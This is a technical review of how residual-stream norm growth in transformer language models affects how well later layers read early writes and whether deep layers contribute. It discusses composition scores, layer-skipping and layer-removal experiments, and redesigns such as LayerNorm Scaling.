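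The signal equals the noise when a write's share of the stream is 1/√d, which is 2.5 percent in GPT-2 XL and 1.6 percent in a stream of width 4,096. In GPT-2 XL, a share of 20 percent takes about 47 layers to fall to 2.5 percent, which is almost the depth of the model. A single head's write usually starts with a smaller share. If an attention sublayer writes a vector 20 percent as long as the stream, and its 25 heads contribute perpendicular vectors of equal length, each head starts with a share of 4 percent. Its signal is 1.6 times the noise at first and falls below the noise after about 11 layers.

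These figures assume that the reading direction is perfectly aligned with the write. If the cosine between them is c, the ratio becomes s · c · √d, so at a cosine of 0.5 the signal in the first example barely exceeds the noise. Training does produce later neurons tuned to particular writes. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) examined 623 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small and found 2,066 in which the cosine between the later neuron's input weights and the earlier neuron's output weights was at least 0.5 in absolute value. Random directions would produce none. On ordinary text, the activations of such pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

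Experiments also suggest that a few directions can carry important information. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) identified low-dimensional signals between GPT-2's heads and found that they affect what the receiving heads compute. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how a model reassembles words that the tokenizer has split. The vectors written by three heads in layer 1 have a mean cosine of only 0.053 with the direction of the word's canonical embedding, but the heads' combined projection onto that direction moderately predicts whether the reassembly succeeds (rank correlation 0.52).

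Wang removed two directions from the stream of GPT-2 small at every layer. This destroyed 92 percent of the benefit the model gets from seeing a passage of random tokens a second time, while removing two random directions destroyed 0.2 percent. The loss on ordinary text rose by 1.6 nats, so the removal also harmed other abilities. In Pythia-6.9B the loss rose by 8.6 nats, so much damage that we can conclude little from its failure to copy. These experiments support the idea that reading needs few directions, but none measured what share of the stream's norm the important directions held, so they don't test how small that share can be.

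### Where the estimate fails

Real streams favour some directions over others, but the calculation assumes that the rest of the stream points in a random direction. Suppose the stream has a norm of 187 and half its squared norm lies in one component, which then has a norm of 132. A reading direction with a cosine of 0.1 to this component picks up 13 from it, more than the signal of 10. If the component is the same for every token, a neuron's bias can largely cancel it. In attention, it adds about the same amount to every score, which has little effect on the softmax output. If the component varies between tokens, it can hide the signal.

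Later layers can also change the content written by earlier ones. If each of 30 layers removed 3 percent of what remained of an early write, 40 percent would be left, and the signal would be 4, below the noise of 4.7. The layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B write partly against the stream, but their cosines don't show which content they reduce. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that later heads can either amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote.

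One head in GPT-2 small may act as an amplifier. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that head 7 in layer 4 attends mostly from each token to itself, reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read from. They suggest that it relays information, but acknowledge that the same information could pass through the stream without it. Such a relay could restore a signal's share of the stream, but it would also amplify any noise already present along the same direction, so it could protect the signal only from noise that later layers add.

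Csordás and colleagues directly tested which layers of Llama 3.1 70B still depend on earlier ones. They removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer and measured how much that later layer's write changed, without propagating the change to subsequent layers. This measurement includes the effects of normalization and interference, which the estimate can only approximate. Layers with strong direct effects on each other were not necessarily close together, so distant later layers can still read some early writes.

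### Source and destination tokens

An attention head reads two streams whenever one token attends to another. The query comes from the destination token i, which receives information, and the key and value come from the source token j. Each token has its own normalization scale. Leaving out biases and absorbing the gains into the matrices, the score before softmax is

scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / (σᵢ σⱼ √d_head)

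where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, σᵢ and σⱼ are the normalization scales, and d_head is the dimension of the head's queries and keys. The head then writes

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ / σⱼ

at the destination, where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and W_OV combines the value and output matrices.

If earlier layers add unrelated content to the destination token, its scale σᵢ rises and all its attention scores shrink by the same factor, so its attention becomes more even. If they add unrelated content to one source token, only that token's score shrinks, and the head attends more to other tokens. For example, if two source tokens contain a matching component of length 10 but their streams have norms of 150 and 250, that component contributes 1.67 times as much to the first token's score as to the second's.

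Tokens with massive activations are an extreme case, because normalization shrinks the rest of their content almost to zero. If a head reads only from directions outside the few huge coordinates, normalization doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio of its input, but both signal and noise become tiny compared with the head's biases and with what it reads from other tokens.

The destination's norm matters again when the head adds its output, because it affects how large a share of the residual stream that output makes up. The length of the moved information depends on its normalized size at the source, the attention weight and the head's matrices, so its share can be larger or smaller at the destination than at the source.

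### How one head feeds another

One head can influence a later head by changing its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Their best-known example is induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. An early head writes the identity of the preceding token into each token's residual stream. A later head, the induction head, uses this information in its keys, which is K-composition. Its query then matches the key of the token that followed the earlier occurrence, so the head attends to that token.

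To see what the remaining share does here, split both tokens' streams into the early head's write, wᵢ or wⱼ, and everything else, x̄ᵢ or x̄ⱼ. Wang multiplies out the score and gets four terms:

x̄ᵢᵀ W_QK x̄ⱼ + x̄ᵢᵀ W_QK wⱼ + wᵢᵀ W_QK x̄ⱼ + wᵢᵀ W_QK wⱼ

The second term is K-composition, the third is Q-composition, and the last involves the early head on both sides. Normalization divides all four by σᵢσⱼ. K-composition is therefore proportional to the write's share at the source, and Q-composition to its share at the destination. The last term is proportional to the product of the two shares, which is 0.28 percent when both are 5.3 percent. Wang omits this term from the analysis for a separate reason, having proved that its normalized score can never exceed the scores for Q- or K-composition.

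### Composition scores and what they leave out

Elhage and colleagues introduced a score for composition that needs only the weights. With R as the matrix through which the later head reads and W as the matrix through which the earlier head writes, it is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The score lies between 0 and 1. Under random orientation, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036 in GPT-2 small.

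Multiplying either matrix by a constant doesn't change the score C. If two heads have the same score with a reader and their writes are equally well aligned, but one writes vectors of length 5 and the other of length 20, the second delivers four times as much. The score also doesn't depend on the residual stream at the reader. In GPT-2 XL, the same write would be 4.9 times smaller after normalization at layer 41 than at layer 5, before the normalization gains are applied.

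Three steps correct for this.

1. Multiply the normalization gains into the reader's matrix and, for LayerNorm, remove the mean. Call the result R̃.
2. Run the model on text and record the vector w that the earlier head writes.
3. Compute ‖R̃w‖/σ, using the normalization scale σ at the token and layer where the later head reads.

Dividing ‖R̃w‖ by ‖R̃x‖ instead, where x is the whole stream, gives the norm of the earlier head's contribution relative to that of everything the later head reads through that matrix. The normalization scale cancels in this ratio.

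The first step alone can change the results a great deal. Yamagiwa and colleagues listed the 20 pairs with the highest composition scores in GPT-2 small for each of queries, keys and values, before and after applying this step to the weights. Only 16 of the 60 pairs appeared in both lists (1 for queries, 4 for keys and 11 for values). Multiplying every coordinate by the same gain would not change the scores, so the differences must come from uneven gains or from removing the mean, not from the general rise of the gains with depth.

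Yamagiwa and colleagues propose a different measure, the Projection Kernel, which compares the subspaces that the heads' matrices span and ignores how strongly the matrices weight each direction. It kept 57 of its 60 top pairs, so it is more stable, but it doesn't measure the length of the write or the norm of the stream either.

TransformerLens used to carry out the first step automatically when it loaded a model. A new loader, introduced in April 2026, keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the older behaviour, and the developers removed the old loader in September. Repeating an older analysis with the current version may therefore give different composition scores.

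Wang applies the first step, but the weights alone don't determine the third, because the normalization scale varies with the input. At a given token, normalization divides everything a reader receives by the same scale, so it can't change which writer ranks highest. But the variation compounds across a chain of readers. If the scale is 10 percent below its average at each of four readers, the total effect is about 1.5 times as strong as the average scales would suggest. Even for one reader, C ranks writers only by alignment, because it divides out the length of each writer's output.

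Composition scores are also noisy in larger models. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score above random pairs. Splitting a head's matrix into components and scoring each one gave a much clearer signal, which suggests that heads pass information through a few directions, which the full matrix mixes with many irrelevant ones.

### What the weights suggest about distance

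Wang computed the score for every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models. Training raises the score for some pairs of heads and lowers it for others. For K-composition in GPT-2 small, 55 percent of head pairs scored significantly above chance and 34 percent significantly below it. For V-composition, half or more of the pairs scored below chance in every model. The random estimate of noise may therefore be too high for values and too low for keys, since a head that reads one signal also picks up writes from many other heads.

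Some of the strongest connections in GPT-2 small span most of the model. Heads in layer 0 align less than chance with heads in layers 1 to 7, but strongly with those in layers 10 and 11. The residual stream norm has grown severalfold by those later layers, so layer 0's output needs good alignment to remain readable there. Training may have produced the alignment for this reason, but this can't be determined from the weights alone. Wang stresses that the scores describe potential connections, not the information that flows through them.

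Wang counts a pair of heads as linked if its score is unusually high among pairs at the same distance. The median distance between linked heads is five layers, compared with four for all possible pairs. This doesn't mean that distant heads communicate more strongly, because comparing pairs at the same distance removes any general decline in score with distance.

Evidence that later layers read the embedding, the earliest part of the stream, is similarly hard to interpret. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the share of neurons whose alignment with the embedding matrix is above chance exceeds the share below chance by 8 percentage points. In layer 11, the difference is 88 points. Late neurons may still read the original token, even though its embedding is by then a small share of the stream. But GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and output, so these neurons may instead be reading the tokens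 that the model is about to predict.

Researchers can still use the weights to identify groups of heads that work together. Wang divided GPT-2 small's heads into groups by their scores and found all five known induction heads in one group of 30. Fixing the output of this group at its average removed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to copy from earlier in the text. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 percent, and fixing random groups of the same size in the same layers typically removed about 2 percent.

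### Comparing heads by the norm of their output

Another way to judge a head is by the length of what it writes. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) introduced this as an alternative to looking at attention weights alone. A head multiplies each source token's transformed vector by the attention weight, so a token can receive a lot of attention and contribute little. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. These contributions are comparable within one head because they all enter the same stream at the same layer.

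Late heads have an advantage over early ones by the same measure. In GPT-2 XL, attention outputs grow with the residual stream until around layer 30, where a typical head writes a vector three times as long as one at layer 5. The table tracks two such heads, with a stream norm of 50 at layer 5.

| | Head in layer 5 | Head in layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Stream norm when the head writes | 50 | 150 |
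| Norm of the write | 2 | 6 |
| Relative update size | 4% | 4% |
| Remaining share at layer 20 | 2.1% | not yet written |
| Remaining share at layer 41 | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The later head looks three times as important by raw norm, although both heads changed the stream by the same proportion when they wrote to it. Raw norm is the right way to compare their remaining shares at layer 41, where both writes are part of the same stream. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* makes the corresponding point about the final normalization, which rescales all heads by about the same amount at a given step and so doesn't change their order. But other heads and MLPs could use the early head's output for 25 more layers, and a comparison at layer 41 leaves out these indirect effects.

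Some studies avoid the problem by rescaling each head separately. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) records the norm of each head's output at every step of text generation, then standardizes each head's series before comparing heads, so growth across layers has no effect. The method can show which heads become more active at the same time, but it removes real differences in size, so a head that writes almost nothing counts as much as one that writes a lot.

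### How far back GPT-2 XL needs to read

If early writes fade enough, later layers should work without them. Researchers tested this in GPT-2 XL by letting each sublayer read only what the last k layers had written. They define the model's effective layer horizon as the smallest k that leaves its behaviour essentially unchanged. A short horizon would make it easier to search for circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together, because one could ignore connections between distant layers.

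With very small k, the model's loss was almost 9. As k increased, the loss fell smoothly towards the normal value of 3.14, dropping most steeply between k = 10 and k = 25. The researchers interpret this as a roughly exponential decline in the importance of older layers. The much shallower GPT-2 small showed no clear horizon.

Cutting off everything before the last k layers removes exactly the stream as it was k layers earlier. At a growth factor of 1.045 per layer, the removed vector is 64 percent as long as the current stream for k = 10, 33 percent for k = 25 and 17 percent for k = 40. The model therefore loses a large part of its input over most of the tested range, which makes the rise in loss unsurprising.

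The loss would fall as k increased even if old writes were as important as recent ones, because a larger k leaves more layers unaffected. A layer with fewer than k layers before it can still read everything they wrote. At k = 25, this applies to more than half of the model's 48 layers, and at k = 40 only the last eight lose anything.

The cut also removes the embedding and any large component that all tokens share, so some of the damage may come from giving the sublayers unfamiliar inputs rather than from losing information about the text. Replacing the old part of the stream with its average over many texts would reduce this problem, since the average keeps the shared components.

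To control for the confounder, the researchers suggest applying the restriction only from layer 20 onwards when testing values of k up to 20. Every affected layer would then lose some of its input at each k below 20, but the test would not cover the first 20 layers. Even a clear horizon of 25 layers would save little work in a search for circuits, because 875 of the 1,128 pairs of layers in GPT-2 XL are at most 25 layers apart.

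## Whether norm growth makes later layers ineffective

An early layer's write becomes a smaller part of the residual stream as the stream grows, but a later layer's write may be a small part from the start. If so, the later layers of a deep model might contribute little. Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens in most current language models and call it the curse of depth. They say nearly half of the layers contribute something, but much less than expected.

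1. In a pre-norm model, the variance of the stream's coordinates builds up from layer to layer.
2. A large variance pushes the derivative of each block towards the identity matrix.
3. A block with such a derivative hardly transforms its input.
4. The deep layers are therefore largely wasted.

The variance is the square of the standard deviation σ, so it grows with the square of the norm. The derivative, also called the Jacobian, is a matrix that describes how a small change in the stream before a block changes the stream after it. If this matrix is the identity, the small change passes through unaltered, and what the block adds to the stream stays the same.

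### The variance and gradient bounds

For a sublayer f that reads a normalized stream, the derivative is

∂(x + f(LN(x)))/∂x = I + (∂f/∂LN) · (∂LN/∂x)

The last factor is inversely proportional to σ, so if f stays the same, everything except the identity matrix I shrinks as σ grows.

To find out how fast σ rises, Sun and colleagues derive a rule for one layer,

σ²ₗ₊₁ = σ²ₗ · Θ(1 + 1/σₗ)

where Θ hides constant factors. They conclude that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. They then bound the derivative of the final stream of an L-layer model with respect to its first input. Its norm is at most the product, over all layers, of

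1 + A/σₗ + B/σₗ²

where A and B depend on the model's dimensions, the sequence length and the size of the weights. If the variance grows exponentially, this product stays below a constant M however many layers the model has. If the variance grows linearly, the paper gives a bound proportional to L. From the constant bound, Sun and colleagues infer that very deep layers act almost as identity maps.

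Exponential growth is the upper end of their range, and their rule gives slower growth. With the hidden constants set to 1, as in their proof, the rule becomes σ²ₗ₊₁ = σ²ₗ + σₗ. The standard deviation then rises by about one half per layer, so the variance grows roughly as l²/4. At that rate the product increases as a power of L, and the constant bound M no longer applies.

The proof assumes that the stream and the weights are independent, with normally distributed entries of mean zero. The writes would then be uncorrelated with the stream, so the term σₗ would drop out of the rule and the variance would grow only linearly, as it does in an untrained model. This assumption fails in trained models, since the writes in GPT-2 XL point partly along the stream. The proof also assumes that each head spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens, but many trained heads put most of their attention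 on the first token.

### Whether deep blocks become identity maps

A product of derivatives can be bounded without any single block being close to the identity. For example, a product of a hundred rotations has norm 1, even if each rotation turns its input by 90 degrees.

The argument is stronger for individual blocks. Each block's derivative differs from the identity by at most A/σₗ + B/σₗ², which shrinks as σₗ grows if A and B stay the same. But A and B both depend on the size of the weights, which the proof assumes is the same in every layer. In GPT-2 XL, the vectors that later layers add to the stream lengthen about as fast as the stream itself, largely because of the weights. If A grows in proportion to σₗ, the bound doesn't shrink.

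In a 130-million-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps, the variance reached 175 at the last layer but stayed fairly stable in the shallow layers. This confirms that variance builds up, but a large variance means little by itself because it depends on the model's overall scale, which one can change without affecting any prediction.

Sun and colleagues also plot the derivatives of blocks in LLaMA2-7B, averaged over tokens. The off-diagonal entries fade with depth, as the argument predicts. Averaging may cause some of this fading. If an entry is 0.3 for one token and −0.3 for another, its average is zero, although the block isn't an identity map for either token.

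A block that changes the stream very little can still decide a prediction. Suppose that, in a stream of width 4,096, one candidate token trails another by one logit, and the difference between their vectors in the output matrix has length 1. A late block writes a vector that points along this difference, toward the trailing token, and is 5 percent as long as the stream. This turns the stream by less than 3 degrees. The final normalization scales the stream to norm 64, so the write adds 0.05 × 64 = 3.2 logits to the trailing token's score relative to the other. That token now leads by 2.2 logits, and its share of the two tokens' combined probability rises from 27 to 90 percent.

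### Removing one layer at a time

The derivative bounds therefore can't establish that deep layers are wasted, but removing layers tests this more directly. Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Removing an early layer severely damaged performance. Beyond about the 18th layer, many layers could be removed individually with little loss, and sometimes with a small gain. Larger models had more such layers.

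In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, removing deep layers instead reduced accuracy substantially, while removing early ones did little harm. However, BERT is trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and the researchers tested it on SQuAD, which requires finding the answer to a question in a given passage. The contrast could come from the training or the test as well as from the placement of the normalization.

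Sun and colleagues' two 130-million-parameter LLaMA models avoid this problem because they differ only in normalization. On ARC-e, an easier companion to the ARC-C science questions, the later layers were again more important in the post-norm model, while removing most layers after the first caused almost no loss in the pre-norm model. Where normalization is placed evidently affects which layers a model can do without.

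It is less clear that norm growth is the reason. Norm growth should make layers gradually less important, but in the small pre-norm model most layers after the first were already dispensable. The test may also be too coarse. A pre-norm model almost twice as large scored only 40 percent on ARC-e after fine-tuning, and guessing gives about 25 percent, so the small model had little accuracy to lose.

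Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option gets the highest score, so removing a layer can change every probability without changing the result. According to Csordás and colleagues, earlier researchers found that removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU but a larger effect on mathematics. Removing one layer at a time can also miss redundancy, because if two layers do the same job, a model may perform well without either one but not without both.

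### Skipping a layer and following the consequences

A layer can affect a model's output indirectly, when later layers use what it writes to the residual stream, or directly, through the output matrix. Csordás and colleagues measured both effects in Llama 3.1 70B on 10 GSM8K problems.

They ran each problem normally and then again with one layer skipped, so the next layer received the stream as it was before the skipped layer. They let the change carry through the rest of the model, unlike in their test of direct effects between layers. For every later layer, they divided the norm of the change in its write by the norm of the original write, and kept the largest value over all tokens and problems. For the output, they measured the distance between the two runs' token probabilities.

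Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what later layers added to the residual stream, while skipping one in the second half had only a weak effect. However, the second-half layers were as important as the others for the output probabilities.

In a variant of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Layers in the second half now had almost no effect on later computation, apart from a few at the very top, and much less effect on predictions than first-half layers. The abstract's claim of a much smaller effect on "output predictions" is true only for these later tokens.

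Part of the decline follows from the architecture. What a layer writes to the residual stream can affect other tokens only through attention in later layers, and layer 70 of this 80-layer model has only 10 layers after it. But this can't explain why the effect is already weak just after the middle, where almost 40 layers remain.

Taking the largest value strengthens the finding that late layers have little influence on the layers after them, because even the most affected token changed little. But a layer could also score highly by mattering for a single token, which weakens the finding that late layers are equally important for the output. Averages over more text would show how often the late layers are needed.

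### Refining the prediction

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the probabilities for the next token. To check this, they used the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and the output matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer, and compared the resulting probabilities with the model's actual output. Near the middle of the model, the difference began to fall, and the five most probable tokens began to overlap much more with the final five. A layer's effect on later tokens fades at about the same depth.

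Whether such refinement is wasteful depends on the purpose. Language models train on the full probability distribution, so small corrections reduce the training loss, but they are less useful to someone who only needs the most probable answer. This may be why late layers look dispensable on MMLU but important when measured by output probabilities.

The second half of the model may only refine predictions, and the model does not use more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues computed the average depth of the layers that influence later tokens, weighted by the size of their influence. This average did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. They used 20 examples for each level of difficulty.

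The training task may also influence how much depth a model uses. Csordás and colleagues trained small standard transformers on arithmetic problems, some to predict both the question and the answer and others to predict only the answer. The models trained only on the answer used more of their layers on it, perhaps because questions are hard to predict and take up capacity. Both groups had the same architecture, so pre-norm alone does not determine how many layers a model uses. However, this evidence comes from inspecting four examples by hand, and the experiment did not compare the models' norms.

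### Controlled changes in depth and variance

If variance makes layers ineffective, reducing it should make them more useful. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* by training models from scratch. They first varied the number of layers at a fixed width and tuned the learning rate for each depth.

In one test, a layer was replaced with the linear map that best reproduces its output. The layer counted as useful if this raised the model's loss by more than 10 percent.

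| Layers | Parameters | Perplexity | Useful layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 13.72 | 12 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13.65 | 13 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 13.53 | 15 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 13.47 | 18 |

Deeper models had higher variance at the last layer, and the derivatives of their layers were closer to the identity. Adding 20 layers to the smallest model produced only 6 more useful layers and improved perplexity by about 2 percent. The counts are somewhat uncertain, because the paper's text gives the 12-layer model a score of 0.75, which would mean 9 useful layers.

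A layer that fails this test can be replaced with a linear map, but it may still be far from an identity map, because a linear map can rotate or stretch the stream a great deal. The threshold is also high. A 10 percent increase in loss, from 2.60 to 2.86, would raise perplexity from 13.47 to about 17.5. Muhtar and colleagues say that few layers fall near the threshold, but their own check suggests otherwise. In a 32-layer model, 23 layers count as useful at a threshold of 5 percent, but only 14 do at 20 percent.

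They then tried to lower the variance through what they call sparsity, a broad term for anything that reduces how many weights, attention links or parts of the network take part in a computation. Their theoretical argument uses a simplified recursion,

rₗ₊₁ = rₗ + Wₗ(Dₗ rₗ)

where Dₗ sets some coordinates to zero and Wₗ is a random matrix. The fewer coordinates Dₗ keeps, the lower the upper limit on the variance. But the recursion has no normalization, so it allows exponential growth even with fixed weights, which a pre-norm model does not. Muhtar and colleagues themselves describe the recursion as an abstract proxy for transformers.

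In experiments, mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many small MLPs, had a third to a sixth of the variance of ordinary models that use the same number of parameters per token. In the larger pair of models, 94 percent of the mixture-of-experts model's layers were useful, compared with 81 percent of the ordinary model's. Letting all attention heads in a layer share the same keys and values halved the variance in a 16-layer model, but raised the number of useful layers only from 13 to 14.

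These changes do more than lower the variance, so the better scores may have other causes. Weight decay provides a clearer test because it doesn't change the architecture. The table shows the results for 16-layer models with 1.2 billion parameters.

| Weight decay | Perplexity | Useful layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 15.20 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 13 |
| 1.0 | 15.55 | 11 |
| 3.0 | 773.42 | 10 |

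The variance fell as weight decay increased, but the number of useful layers rose by one and then fell. Training on longer texts also reduced the variance, while the number of useful layers rose from 11 with texts of 256 tokens to 13 with 2,048, then fell to 12 with 8,192. Muhtar and colleagues call this over-dampening, meaning that suppressing the variance too much reduces what the model can learn. In another test, scaling down the initial weights cut the final variance by about a third without changing the number of useful layers.

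Low variance is therefore not enough to make layers useful. High variance could still be harmful, but most of the differences are only one or two layers out of 16, too small to measure such an effect precisely.

### Averaging over similar layers

Liu and colleagues suggest a reason other than norm growth for the small contribution of each layer. They propose that most layers do similar work with different errors, and that adding their outputs averages the errors out.

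Suppose that each of L layers contributes 1/L of the required change to the stream, with an independent error of size e/L. Independent errors in a high-dimensional stream add up like perpendicular vectors, so the total error is

√L · e/L = e/√L

Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error. The part of the loss that depends on depth is therefore proportional to 1/L, so doubling the number of layers, L, halves it.

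The researchers compared this with two other ways a model could use depth. In the first, each layer builds more abstract features from those of the layer before, so simple inputs should need fewer layers. But in Pythia-410m, the middle layers turn almost every token by a similar angle. In the second, the layers are small steps along a smooth path. In a well-trained model with L layers, the error of each step would then be about 1/L², and the depth-dependent loss would typically fall as 1/L³.

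To find the actual exponent, Liu and colleagues used 203 data points that other researchers had reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted

loss = a/mᵖ + b/Lᵠ + c/Dˢ + loss₀

where m is the width, L the number of layers and D the number of training tokens. The fit gave a depth exponent q of 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the predicted value of 1 and far from 3. When they left out the first and last layers, which behave differently from the rest, it was 1.1 ± 0.2.

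The exponent is less certain than these figures suggest. The deeper Chinchilla models are also wider, which makes it hard to separate the effects of depth and width. When Liu and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of the data, the depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The main estimate of 1.2 is more than nine standard deviations above that average, so the fitting procedure may not always reach the same solution.

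They also trained small residual networks to imitate a deeper, 128-layer network. When the deep network's weights varied randomly from layer to layer, the stream did not follow a smooth path and the depth exponent was close to 1. When all its layers had the same weights, the exponent rose to 3 if training converged but stayed near 1 if it did not. An exponent of 1 could therefore result from averaging or from incompletely trained steps along a smooth path. Liu and colleagues favour averaging for language models because the writes of neighbouring layers correlate too weakly for a smooth path.

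The work that layers share may differ between parts of the model. In Pythia-12b, Liu and colleagues disrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle" in a prompt about its location, then restored the residual stream at one token and layer at a time. Restoring it in either of two separate groups of layers helped to recover the answer "Seattle". The earlier group seems to gather information about the building, and the later one seems to extract the city. Averaging could occur within each group.

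### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results when one skips a layer in the second half of a model.

| Explanation | Effect on later layers | Effect on the current prediction | How the effect changes with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution by norm growth | Small | Small | Both effects shrink as the relative update size falls |
| Refinement of the output | Small | Can be large | Effect on later layers drops where refinement begins |
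| Averaging over similar layers | Small | Small for each layer | Both similar across a group of layers |

Later layers and the output matrix both receive the residual stream after normalization, so if dilution occurs, a large norm should weaken a late layer's effect on both. In Llama 3.1 70B, only the effect on later layers fell. Late layers probably write in directions that affect the output matrix's result but have little effect on later layers, which fits refinement better than dilution.

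Qwen 3 32B provides further evidence against dilution. Its late layers write longer vectors relative to the stream than its early layers do, yet Csordás and colleagues found that these late layers, too, have little effect on later tokens. This pattern therefore doesn't require updates that are small relative to the stream.

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. Several similar layers could refine a prediction by averaging their corrections. Refinement could also explain why the relative update size drops in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, because a nearly finished prediction needs only small corrections. In that case, norm growth would not be limiting the late layers' updates.

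Norm growth can be the limit only if something stops training from giving late layers larger weights, and weight decay is the obvious candidate. But in the 16-layer models that Muhtar and colleagues trained, removing weight decay did not increase the number of useful layers, which was 12 without decay and 13 with the usual decay of 0.1. A difference of one layer is too small to rule out some effect. A stronger test would measure each layer's relative update size and the effect of skipping it in both models.

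## Models built to limit norm growth

If norm growth weakens late layers, a model whose stream grows less should make better use of them. Several groups have trained redesigned models based on this reasoning, and each model can be used to test it. But rescaling the stream at each depth can flatten the norm curve without changing the computation. A redesign can strengthen late layers only if it changes the size of their writes relative to the stream, or makes useful writes easier to learn.

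### Damping what each layer reads

Sun and colleagues (2025) proposed LayerNorm Scaling as a remedy for the curse of depth. In layer l, it multiplies every normalized input by 1/√l:

x ← x + Sublayer(Norm(x)/√l)

The factor is 1 at the first layer, one half at the fourth and about one fifth at the 24th. Layers with smaller inputs usually add shorter vectors to the residual stream, so its norm grows more slowly.

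A shorter write also changes the stream less. Suppose the embedding and all undamped writes have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The stream then enters layer 24 with norm 4.9, and the layer turns it by 12 degrees. If damping shortens layer l's write to 1/√l, the stream enters layer 24 with norm 2.2, but the layer turns it by only 5 degrees. Damping would therefore reduce the effect of late layers unless training lengthened their writes.

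Training can easily undo the damping, because the normalization gain can absorb a constant factor. At layer 24, a gain 4.9 times as large cancels it. A model with LayerNorm Scaling can therefore compute the same functions as an ordinary pre-norm model, and the two differ only in where training starts and how it proceeds. Srivastava and Kanan found that the gains of a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters largely undid the damping. Before attention, the product of the gain and the damping factor never fell below about 75 percent of its first-layer value, although the factor alone falls to 20 percent. Some damping remained relative to the ordinary model, whose gains roughly doubled with depth and whose final norm was about 1.9 times that of the scaled model.

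In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested whether late layers do more under this design. They trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens, and compared LayerNorm Scaling with ordinary pre-norm on three measures.

- The depth score is Csordás and colleagues' weighted average depth of the layers that influence later tokens. LayerNorm Scaling lowered it.
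- The overlap between a layer's five most probable tokens and the final five was higher in earlier layers with LayerNorm Scaling.
- Early-exit accuracy is the accuracy of intermediate predictions, here on a task about tracking the values of variables. It peaked earlier with LayerNorm Scaling.

For the last two measures, they trained a small correction for each layer before the final normalization and output matrix, so a difference in scale alone should not affect the comparison. All three results point to less use of late layers at both model sizes. The larger model's loss hardly changed (1.97, compared with 1.96 for pre-norm). Its accuracy rose from 34.8 to 44.4 percent on a set of synthetic reasoning tasks but fell from 13.8 to 11.0 percent on mathematical word problems.

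Kapl and colleagues also trained pre-norm models that start shallow and grow during training by adding copies of four middle layers at a time. These models used their late layers more than the ordinary 24-layer model did by all three measures. On the variable task, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the accuracy of the grown models kept rising up to the last layer. The grown models have the same update rule as the ordinary one and no limit on the norm, so a model can evidently make better use of its depth even without one.

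Srivastava and Kanan did find a lower loss with LayerNorm Scaling than with pre-norm (2.46 versus 2.55) at 6.7 billion parameters, after 11.7 billion tokens at the same learning rate. They used different data and far fewer tokens per parameter than Kapl and colleagues, which may explain the disagreement. A lower loss would not show which layers produced the improvement.

### Storing length and direction separately

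Figliolia and Millidge of the AI company Zyphra propose a more radical redesign in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*. Their network stores the stream as a vector u with fixed norm √d and a separate number ρ for the length, so the full stream is ρu. Each sublayer updates the stream in four steps.

1. The sublayer reads u and computes an output, and the network subtracts the output's mean.
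2. The network removes the part of the output that is parallel to u and rescales the rest to norm √d. Call the result p.
3. It multiplies p by αm. The number α is a learned constant for the sublayer, and m lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how well u matches a set of learned directions.
4. It adds αm·p to u, rescales the sum to norm √d, and multiplies ρ by the factor it has just divided out.

Because p is perpendicular to u and equally long, αm determines both the growth factor and the turning angle:

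g = √(1 + α²m²) and θ = arctan(αm)

The norm still grows under this rule, since a perpendicular write always lengthens the stream. With αm = 0.3, a sublayer turns the stream by 17 degrees and lengthens it by 4.4 percent, whatever the norm was before. Late writes can therefore be as large relative to the stream as early ones. An early write's share of the stream still shrinks, to 27 percent of its original value after 30 such sublayers.

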